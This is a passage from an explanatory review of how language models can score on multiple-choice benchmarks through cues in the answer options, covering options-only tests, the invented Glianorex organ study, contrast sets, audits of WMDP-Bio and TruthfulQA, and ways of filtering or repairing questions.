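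The other main argument is that both formats rank people in much the same order. A meta-analysis by Rodriguez, one of Haladyna's co-authors, found an average correlation of 0.92 between scores in the two formats across 21 studies that used the same question stems in both. In data from large international school surveys, Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found that German pupils' scores in each format correlated with their school grades about equally, at around 0.5.

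Typed and multiple-choice scores can correlate highly even when cueing has a large effect. Suppose three students score 50%, 65% and 80% on typed questions, and 70%, 80% and 90% with options. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though the options added 20 points for the weakest student and 10 for the strongest. A medical school can allow for this by raising the pass mark, and *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* suggests a similar adjustment. But raising the pass mark doesn't change the fact that 70% overstates how many answers the weakest student could produce without options.

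More recent evidence suggests that typed answers may track general performance somewhat better. *Identifying academic success and underperformance* (van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 902 Leiden students' average grades for the year with their scores on the typed and multiple-choice sections of one exam. In a statistical model that included both scores, a typed score one standard deviation higher went with grades 0.63 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.36 for multiple choice. Most of the exams behind those grades were multiple choice, which should have favoured that format. However, the two sections had different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

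### What carries over to language models

The correlations come from people who had usually studied much the same material, and whose ability to recognise answers tends to improve along with their ability to produce them. Whether the two abilities also improve together in language models has to be measured separately, especially since developers can train models on multiple-choice questions. The three models in the earlier table ranked in the same order in both formats, but the gaps between them changed, so no single adjustment of the pass mark would correct for the change of format. GPT-5.6 Luna led MedGemma 4B by 11 points with options and by 27 without, while MedGemma led Llama 3.1 8B by 16 points with options and by 9 without.

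The argument about testing time also depends on human limits. A school has only a few hours with each student, but a model can answer thousands of free-text questions in a benchmark, so marking becomes the main constraint. Marking was quick in the British and Dutch trials because hundreds of students answered the same question, often in the same words, and identical answers could be marked together. This does not transfer easily to benchmarks, where each question usually gets only one answer per model and there are far fewer duplicates.

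Item-writing rules, which researchers have also begun to apply to AI benchmarks, target cues that people are known to use. A model may use other cues, as the classifier trained on the options of MMLU-Pro may have done. A model that sees one question at a time also can't use some of the tricks that people can. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, an analysis of a Spanish exam, describes pairs of questions about the same image in which one question could reveal the answer to the other.

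Models are also easier to compare across formats than students are. A student who has seen the options cannot forget them, so the human trials had to randomise the order or give each version of a question to different people. A researcher can put the same question to a model in two separate conversations, and nothing from the first will affect the second.

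## Experiments that withhold the question or the needed knowledge

In an options-only test, a researcher deletes the stem and asks the model to pick the correct answer from the options. For the ferritin question, the model would see only the names of the four blood tests. A model that scores above chance over many such items must be using information in the options or remembering the items.

Researchers have also kept the question but made the answer impossible to know, by asking about an organ that does not exist. In both kinds of experiment, a model can score well only by means other than understanding the question and knowing the answer.

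### Choosing without the stem

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested four open models, the largest of which was Meta's LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, on the benchmarks MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, which consisted only of the options and the letter of the correct one.

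The researchers compared the scores with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The models beat this baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 had the largest margin, 33 percentage points on HellaSwag, where it chose the correct answer 58.5% of the time without seeing the questions. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag had correct answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so a difference in style may have revealed the correct answers.

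Balepur and colleagues then tested whether memory could explain these scores. They kept the question but made the options useless by leaving them blank, omitting them or repeating the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then beat the baseline, which happened once, by a small margin. The test would miss a model that remembered the right answer but not its letter.

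They also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the correct option and one wrong one got half a mark, the average score from guessing between the two. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they had apparently been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison scored higher when they saw one option at a time.

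Finally, they asked each model to invent a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly. Replacing the invented questions with random ones from the benchmark lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions carried useful information. The researchers read 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly this way. In 43, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the hidden original. None matched the original word for word.

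A model that sees only the options may answer correctly because the item is badly written. For example, if three options are causes of anaemia and the fourth is a cause of deafness, the mismatch gives away the answer. But the model may also work out from four well-written options what an examiner would probably ask about them, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

All four of those models are now old, but newer ones can do the same. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models beat chance when shown only the options, although reasoning for longer did not significantly raise their scores. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that the options-only scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet on legal questions were 18 percentage points apart. Even if one model does poorly on a benchmark's options alone, another may do much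 better. When the researchers made Sonnet write out its reasoning, its accuracy on 400 questions went from 34.3% to 38.8%, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

### Training a model to find the key

A prompted model can miss cues that a trained one uses, as the rise from 23% to 41% on MMLU-Pro showed. Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier the same way on several other benchmarks.

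They first removed the stem from every question, leaving the options and a record of which one was the key. If a benchmark came with a separate training set, they used it. Otherwise they split the test questions at random into a training half and a test half. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by training it further to name the key in the training items, and measured its accuracy on the held-out items. Memorising the training keys would not help with the held-out items, so any improvement had to come from patterns that recur across the benchmark.

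The table compares the results with chance. The last column uses the earlier guessing formula to estimate the share of items the classifier would have had to solve if it had guessed blindly on the rest.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
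| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

SuperGPQA expands GPQA, and its makers wrote it with the help of language models. MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier received neither the images nor the questions.

TruthfulQA v2 and GoldenSwag are attempts to repair earlier benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and Turner and Kurzeja had shown that picking the odd one out of its four options gave a high score without the question. Its makers responded with a second version that has only one distractor per question, but the classifier still found 83% of the correct answers. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce problems of this kind, and prompted models that see only the options score lower on it than on HellaSwag. The trained classifier, however, scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).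 The selection seems to have removed the cues that prompted models used but left others in place.

Having more options did not make the key harder to find either. The classifier beat chance by 31 points on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, and by only 14 on MMLU, which has four. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the machine-written distractors are the reason. They got an even higher score, 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. Many of the questions also differ between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so the comparison is not clean, but the results all suggest that machine-written options are easier to tell apart.

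Some of the cues are visible to a human reader, such as a correct answer far longer than the wrong ones or the only numerical answer without a unit. The classifier may also have used cues that nobody has identified. Using the cues did not always require much knowledge. DeBERTa, an older kind of language model with about half a billion parameters, reached similar accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2 after the same training, though it learned nothing from items with ten options.

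Holding back half of the items does not completely rule out memorization. Qwen3-4B's original training data may have included some of these benchmarks, and fine-tuning could have trained it to use what it had memorized. Memorization is a less likely explanation for DeBERTa, which is much smaller and came out before most of these benchmarks were in wide use.

Medical benchmarks are vulnerable to the same attack. MMLU includes questions from the US medical licensing exam, and *MedQA-MM* (2026) applied the method to questions about medical images. A 4-billion-parameter model that was given only the options and some information about their source and form chose the correct answer for 51.7% of the questions in a set of difficult cases from the journal *JAMA*. A second model, which was also given the question but not the image, scored 70.2%. The second model was about twice the size of the first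 and had different training data, so the 18.5-point difference does not measure what the question text contributed. Neither model was given an image, so a high score on this set is poor evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

### Reconstructing the hidden question

LLaMA-2's ability to guess the original question suggests that models may have seen the questions before. To test this on the medical benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models the options of 2,576 questions, told them whether the options came from a licensing exam or an entrance exam, and asked them to write each question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each attempt had the same meaning as the original.

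The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the ordinary multiple-choice test, with a correlation of 0.87. This is the pattern one would expect if models do well on these benchmarks because they have memorised them.

The grading does not seem to have inflated the rates by much. Sonnet accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. It judged meaning rather than wording, and the reconstructions it accepted contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, with rare words weighted more heavily. Of the roughly 31,000 attempts, 15 shared a run of 13 or more words with the hidden question, and Sonnet accepted two of those.

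Nananukul and Kejriwal then examined 120 accepted reconstructions, ten from each model, for anything that only memory could supply. The two raters were separate runs of another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both judged that 107 of the 120 could be inferred from the options and standard textbook associations. They agreed that another ten did not test the same thing as the original, so Sonnet had accepted slightly too many. Neither found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

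The ferritin options show how a model might infer a hidden question. Each of the four blood tests has a well-known use, so a model that writes a simple question about one of them has a reasonable chance of matching the hidden question, even if it has never seen it. Options that are all treatments for one disease narrow the possibilities further. A reconstruction rate of a quarter therefore does not mean that a model has memorised a quarter of the benchmark. A simple explanation for the correlation with ordinary scores is that a model that knows more medicine will be better at both reconstructing questions and answering them.

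The inspection is weak evidence on its own, because a question that can be inferred may also have been in the training data. The prompt also asked for the shortest possible stem, with no invented patient details, so a model that had memorized the patient details might have left them out. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider their next test more informative. They gave each model the first half of each of 180 longer questions and asked it to finish them. In one prompt they named the benchmark and asked for the exact wording, and in the other they said only that it was a medical exam question.

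A model that had memorized a benchmark's text should complete it better when the prompt names the benchmark. Average overlap with the true ending, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim completions occurred 10 times out of 2,160 when the prompt named the benchmark and 4 times when it did not. Models that had reconstructed more questions from the options gained no more from the name than the others did.

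The models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. In free text, the difference was larger, at 62.9% against 48.4%. These differences look like an effect of memory, but they could also reflect difficulty, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal held difficulty constant by comparing different models on the same question, and found that those that had reconstructed it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

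These tests make it unlikely that models get their scores mainly by retrieving stored questions, but they do not exclude a milder kind of contamination. A model could have learned from a leaked question that certain symptoms go with a certain drug, and kept that fact without the wording. Neither reconstruction nor completion would detect this, and in a free-text test it would look the same as ordinary medical knowledge.

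### Questions about an imaginary organ

Researchers can avoid the problem of leaked questions by asking about something that was in no model's training data. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* by inventing an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic techniques. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, writing a table of contents first and then one subsection at a time.

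The same two models then wrote four-option questions from their own textbooks, in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 and Claude produced 224, and each translated its questions into French. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of that exam rated the quality of a sample of 100 English questions. Their average ratings were 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7.

Neither the physicians nor the language models had seen the textbooks. The two physicians answered the same 100 questions and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. They said they had to guess because the questions depended on invented terms and on recall of invented facts. The fourteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 63.8% across both languages.

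This average is almost the same as the earlier estimate of 64% for medical questions that newer models could not answer in free text. The match is a coincidence, since the models and questions were different. But the Glianorex result shows that, on at least some four-option questions, a model can score this far above the 25% chance level without being able to produce the answers.

Two of the models were versions of Mistral 7B with extra medical training, which for one of them consisted only of multiple-choice questions. Both beat the original model on the English questions, although no medical training could have taught them about the Glianorex. They may have become better at taking tests, or better at guessing how an unfamiliar disease would behave by analogy with real diseases. Neither improved on the French questions.

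Griot and colleagues also ran an options-only test on their questions with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed either score. The model kept nearly half of its margin above chance without the stem. The rest came from the stem, which contains real medical clues even when the organ is imaginary. For example, the "-itis" in Glianorexiditis, an invented disease, suggests inflammation. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes applied general facts about autoimmune disease to this one, and sometimes chose an option because it was the most specific.

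The main objection to the experiment is that language models wrote the questions. A model may phrase the true option differently from the three false ones, because it takes the true one from a text and makes up the others. Other language models could detect such differences, since they were trained on much the same material. GPT-4 Turbo helped write the questions and was also one of the models tested.

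As precautions, Griot and colleagues started from facts written by a physician, shuffled the options, had people check samples of the text, and repeated the whole procedure with a second model. They acknowledge that some bias may remain, but argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how badly the physicians did. This argument is not convincing, because physicians would miss the cues if those cues are habits of machine writing. Using a second model doesn't help much if both models have the same habits. The trained classifier's results strengthen this objection, because it did best, relative to chance, on benchmarks with many machine-written options.

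The average of 63.8% is therefore probably higher than the same models would have scored on equally unfamiliar questions written by experienced examiners, though how much higher is unknown. Griot and colleagues suggest testing models on clinical findings published after their training ended, which would avoid the need for invented textbooks. Such tests would still need distractors, preferably written by a person.

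### Whether models use the cues when they can read the question

An options-only test can prove that a shortcut exists, but not that a model takes it when it can also see the stem. The Glianorex experiment comes closer to showing this because the models saw complete questions, but they had no relevant knowledge to use instead, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they usually have some. Researchers could hide only part of the stem, as in the FreeMedQA study, but a model may also behave differently when information is missing.

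Two of the researchers behind the 2024 options-only experiment addressed this problem directly. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set, which is a collection of paired questions that have the same options but different answers. The ferritin question could belong to such a pair:

> Which blood test best confirms iron deficiency? (A) serum ferritin (B) blood urea nitrogen
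>
> Which blood test reflects how well the kidneys are working? (A) serum ferritin (B) blood urea nitrogen

A model that looks only at the options has no basis for answering the two questions differently. Whichever option it picks for both, it will get one question right and the other wrong, and score 50%. A cue that points to the correct answer in one question will mislead the model in the other.

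Writing good pairs by hand is slow, and having a language model write them might introduce new cues, so Balepur and Rudinger extracted them from existing questions. They started with 7,611 questions from six datasets on common sense and school science, where options-only scores had been high. They linked two questions whenever the key of each had nearly the same meaning as a distractor in the other, so each answer was a plausible distractor for the other question because a question-writer had already used it as one. An algorithm then selected the largest number of linked pairs that didn't use any question twice, which gave 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of these with versions that had randomly chosen distractors, and all three found the distractors in the contrast set more plausible.

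The researchers tested twelve models from six families, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Many beat chance on the original questions when they saw only the options, so they could use the cues. Any model that ranked high mainly by doing so should have fallen behind on the contrast set, where the cues were useless, but the ranking of the twelve models on full questions was nearly the same in both sets. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 when the prompt contained five solved examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only three or four pairs changed places.

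Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of their models owed its rank mainly to cues in the answer options alone, and that multiple-choice tests may still rank models reliably by knowledge. This is a good answer to the charge that leaderboards reward the models that best exploit such cues. Scores could still be inflated, because a shortcut that every model uses to a similar extent would leave the ranking largely unchanged.

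Suppose one model knows the answers to 70% of a set of two-option questions and another knows 60%. On the remaining questions, both follow a cue that is right 80% of the time, so they score 94% and 92%. On a contrast set, where the cue is right only half the time, they score 85% and 80%. The first model is ahead on both sets, so the rankings agree perfectly, even though both models used the cue on every question they could not answer. Comparing the scores themselves would be more informative, but this is difficult here because the original questions had between two and eight options and those in the contrast set have two.

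The contrast set also contains no medical questions, and none of the twelve models, which all date from 2024 or earlier, was trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Balepur and Rudinger expect the result to hold for benchmarks such as MMLU, where options-only scores are lower, but they did not test this. Their method could be applied to medicine, where the same diagnoses and drugs often appear as the key to one question and a distractor in another.

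## Audits of benchmark questions for giveaway options

A contrast set stops models from benefiting from cues but does not identify the cues. To repair a benchmark or decide which of its questions to trust, researchers need to know which features of the options give away the correct answer and how common those features are.

### What gives the key away

Five kinds of cue recur in these audits, and everyday questions are enough to illustrate them.

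- The key may be longer or more detailed than the distractors: "Why does bread dough rise? (A) salt (B) yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps (C) stirring (D) cold water." Question-writers have to qualify the key until it is strictly true, but they can leave a distractor short.
- One option may be "all of the above": "Which of these is a citrus fruit? (A) lemon (B) lime (C) grapefruit (D) all of the above." Anyone who is sure of the lemon and the lime can choose D without knowing about grapefruit.
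- The key may be the odd one out. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The can is the key, and it is the only option that has to do with a drink.
- The grammar may fit only the key: "A scientist who studies insects is an (A) botanist (B) geologist (C) entomologist (D) physicist."
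- The distractors may belong to another category: "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Mercury (B) the Moon (C) Sirius (D) Halley's Comet." Only Mercury is a planet.

An options-only test would miss the cues in the last two questions, because those cues depend on the words "an" and "planet" in the stem. A benchmark can therefore pass such a test and still contain giveaways.

Cues also differ between benchmarks. HaluEval QA tests whether models can tell accurate answers from invented ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so the shorter answer is more likely to be accurate. In a bank of 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges, always picking the longest option scores 27.8%, barely above chance, according to *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*.

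Namjoo and colleagues looked for such patterns with a deliberately simple classifier. It uses only six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the average length of its words and how varied its words are. None of these takes medical knowledge to measure. They applied the classifier to MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs a real conclusion from PubMedQA with a false one written by a language model. Given a random true answer and a random false one, the classifier would rank them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count alone would give 71%.

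### The WMDP-Bio audits

Giveaway options matter more in a safety test such as WMDP-Bio, because a model that uses cues to pick answers will score higher than its knowledge of hazardous biology justifies.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the 1,273 questions. Always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, would therefore score within two points of gemma-2b-it, the small Google model they studied, which scored 44%. Options such as "all of the above" and "both A and B" were also usually correct. The model tended to choose them regardless of the other options, even when the researchers moved "all of the above" to the top of the list.

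To select questions that the model knew, Farrell and colleagues presented each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 that the model always got right. This rules out luck and a preference for one letter, but not cues in the wording, which move with the option. When the researchers deleted the stems, the model still chose the correct option in all 24 orders for 39 of these questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72. The model may therefore not have needed the stem for about two fifths of the selected questions.

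*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher score of 46% for the longest-option rule. In the same paper, three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the stems. The best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

All three models chose the key in 405 questions, or 31.8%. Independent guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed these "shortcut" questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. The name somewhat overstates the subset's robustness, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models missed it. The three models still averaged about 30% on this subset without the stems, as calculated from the published scores.

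The researchers also built a cloze version, in which the model cannot compare the options because it never sees them together. They attached each of the four answers to the question in turn and measured the probability the model assigned to it. Every additional word lowers an answer's total probability, so they corrected for length before taking the most probable answer as the model's choice. They excluded 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, which left 1,076. The cloze version is still not a free-text test, because the model only has to assign the key a higher probability than three given distractors.

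O'Brien and colleagues needed these subsets to evaluate several models they had trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered out documents about hazardous biology. The table compares two of these models with two widely used open models. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
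|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered data | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Trained on filtered data (weaker of two filters) | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | about chance |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The measured effect of filtering depends on the version of the benchmark. On the full benchmark, the filtered model kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, so filtering seems to have removed less than half of the knowledge being tested. The filtered model kept 49% of that margin on the robust subset and almost none of it on the cloze version.

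The shortcut questions still measure some knowledge. Filtering biology documents out of the training data lowered the score on them by 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 on the robust subset. If models had answered them only by picking the longest option, filtering should have made little difference. Some of these questions may be easy, and others may require some biology to see which option sounds right. Dropping all 405 removes the worst giveaways, but also some questions that measure knowledge.

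### Cues and the removal of knowledge

Other researchers work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. They usually check first whether the model's score on a benchmark such as WMDP falls towards 25%. Then they attack the model by training it further on related material. If the score climbs back, they conclude that the method hid the knowledge rather than removed it.

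Answer cues can distort the results of unlearning tests, both after the knowledge is removed and after an attack meant to recover it. A model that has lost the knowledge but still picks the longest option will score well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the unlearning method will look like a failure. The attack may also restore the model's skill at taking tests, which looks the same as recovered knowledge.

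Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspected that this had happened with WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The longest option was correct in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack had raised the model's accuracy, compared with one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, the comparison is only suggestive. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in biology. An attack that altered their filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version, and they suspect it taught the models general test-taking tricks.

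A multiple-choice score can also understate what a model knows. A model that always picks the same letter will score close to chance whatever it knows. After Farrell and colleagues applied an existing unlearning method to Gemma-2b-it, the model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. O'Brien and colleagues trained both of their models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice examples to check whether unfamiliarity with the format could explain their own result. Each model gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model probably knew less.

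A multiple-choice test can miss the most important effect even when its questions are perfect. One method that Sondej and Yang tried strongly prevented a model from producing hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in a list. Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful, yet a multiple-choice score would have made the method look ineffective.

### BenchMarker

The WMDP audits took a lot of work for a single benchmark. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to automate such audits, using language models to check each question for three kinds of flaw.

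The tool first tests for contamination by searching the web for the question and its answer. A model then checks whether the item appears there more or less word for word.

The second check is for shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try to pick the correct answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models pick the correct answer but guess the wrong question. In the soda-can example, a model would be using a shortcut if it picked the only option that involves a drink, but not if it worked out that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues consider inferring the question much less of a problem.

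The third check uses models to test whether the question follows 19 item-writing rules from education, such as having only one correct answer and making every distractor plausible. Each rule has its own prompt with six examples.

The researchers validated these checks against 8,042 human judgements, about half of which came from an earlier study of university exams. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best models reached moderate agreement, with kappas of 0.44 for contamination, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors in AI benchmarks. On the university exams, the model that did best on AI benchmarks reached only 0.33. It was right in 86% of cases, but only 7% of cases had flaws, so a judge who never reported one would have been right in 93%. More than half of the flaws the model reported were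 therefore false alarms, and its error counts for well-written questions are probably too high.

Balepur and colleagues then audited up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks. They found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions and 45% of the MMLU questions online. Shortcuts affected 12% of the MMLU questions and 31% of the HellaSwag questions. Writing errors were far more common. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two question-writing rules, as did more than 90% of questions in seven of the twelve benchmarks. Benchmarks taken from real exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically, but more of their questions were online, often on study sites.

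On TruthfulQA, the models picked the correct answer from the options alone in 83% of questions, but the tool classed only 6% as shortcuts, because in most of the others the models had also inferred the question. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only accuracy exaggerates the problem. That is a fair criticism of studies that treat every such success as a flaw, but the 6% may be too low. Nearly half of the benchmark is online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions they seemed to infer. A model that infers the question from the options may also be unable to answer it without them.

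Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that the tool had found online and 75% on the rest. Across all twelve benchmarks, they averaged 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 84% on the others. Removing questions found online or questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, in line with the earlier contrast-set result. Removing questions with writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did.

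The twelve benchmarks did not include a specifically medical one, so these rates say little about MedQA or MedMCQA.

### Repairing TruthfulQA

Repairing questions after an audit has found cues in them is hard, as the history of TruthfulQA shows. The benchmark was originally intended for free-text answers and included many paraphrases of each answer to help with grading. When these paraphrases were reused as multiple-choice options, several distractors often had the same meaning.

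Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja proposed two rules for guessing the correct option. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, because only one can be correct. If a question about the length of a race offers "10 kilometres", "10,000 metres" and "42 kilometres", the first two can be eliminated because they are the same distance. The second is to pick the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), calculated that a simple decision tree combining the rules could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. A language model instructed to apply the rules scored about two thirds.

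*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's makers, introduced the two-option version, which keeps the distractor similar in length and format to the key where possible. It also argued that models had not been exploiting the old version much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new one, and models that relied on comparing several distractors should have scored lower. This is weak evidence, because the switch to two options also raised the score expected from guessing from under 25% to 50%.

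The new version removed the paraphrases but kept other cues. The trained classifier found 83% of its correct answers, and Namjoo and colleagues' six features alone identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is partly because the right answer to a question about a popular misconception is often "no".

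Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs of answers one at a time, each time discarding the pair that most strengthened the overall pattern and retraining the classifier. They stopped when the classifier could barely separate true from false answers, then put back any pairs that did not bring the pattern back. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order on those as on the full set. The procedure guarantees little about cues outside the six features, and a trained language model might still find such cues.

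Repairs can also introduce flaws. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, which has machine-written distractors, had more questions with implausible distractors than MMLU (17%, up from 7%) and more with several correct options (22%, up from 10%). In one question the correct answer was "zero", and an added distractor, "does not change", meant the same thing. GoldenSwag, the repaired HellaSwag, had fewer questions with several correct answers (4%, down from 18%) but more with inconsistent grammar (79%, up from 68%). When the researchers asked three recent models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA, more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error.

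### Filtering questions against a model

O'Brien and colleagues avoided rewriting by deleting the questions that models could answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tested how long the benefit of such a filter lasts, using the exam for Ukrainian judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's options in eight random orders, without the stem. He then discarded every question that the model got right at least five times, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. This left 8,128 questions, about two thirds of the bank.

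On the filtered questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone. This is below chance because the filter kept the questions on which Haiku preferred a distractor. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% only because it answered "A" 92% of the time in an exam where A was often correct. A preference for certain letters does not explain the scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini. When Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model's letter preferences alone would have produced, Llama's advantage almost vanished, while GPT-5.6 kept 26.5 points and Gemini 24.

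Memory does not seem to explain the models' scores from the options alone either, although the exam had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor at a time and asked the models to reproduce it, since wording an examiner invented cannot be derived from the law. Gemini came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of suitable questions, but when it saw only the options, it did no better on the questions it seemed to remember than on the others.

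The likelier explanation is that the two models have more legal knowledge. Each option in this exam is a complete legal statement, so a model with enough legal knowledge can often identify the real one without seeing the question. Models that scored higher on the full questions also tended to score higher without the stems. Filtering therefore gives no lasting guarantee, because a question that survives when one model fails to find the key from the options may still be answered that way by a model that has more knowledge or is better at detecting cues. The robust subset of WMDP-Bio has the same weakness, since the three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to select it date from 2025 or earlier.

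Ovcharov's result comes from one exam and one filtering model, so it does not prove that every filter will fail. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

Ovcharov also replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, so that every option stated real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 questions. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable, because a test-taker could rule out whichever option Sonnet picks. But guessing among the other three options would then score only 28%, so the replacement seems to have helped more than Ovcharov acknowledges, at least against Sonnet.

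One exam, a set of Swiss law questions called LEXam, needed no repair. Its stems list numbered statements, and its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the stem. Given only the options, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. A ferritin question in this format might list three statements: (i) ferritin stores iron, (ii) ferritin carries oxygen in the blood, and (iii) inflammation can raise ferritin levels. The options could be "i and ii", "ii and iii", "i and iii" and "all three". These options alone don't give away the key, but a model that sees the stem and knows only that statement ii is false can reject three of them and be left with the right one.

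## Experiments that change the answer options

Filters and rewrites are meant to make a benchmark fairer, but researchers can also change the options to find out how a model was choosing among them. A common change is to replace the correct answer with "none of the other answers is correct" (NOTA).

### The logic of removing the key

The ferritin question would then look like this:

> Which blood test best confirms iron deficiency in an otherwise healthy adult?
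>
> (A) none of the other answers is correct (B) serum sodium (C) prothrombin time (D) blood urea nitrogen

A model that works out from the stem that the answer is ferritin will not find it among the options and will choose A. A model that picks the most familiar or least unlikely option will choose one of the three blood tests. Because the key has been removed, this model cannot recognise it, remember its wording or use a cue in it.

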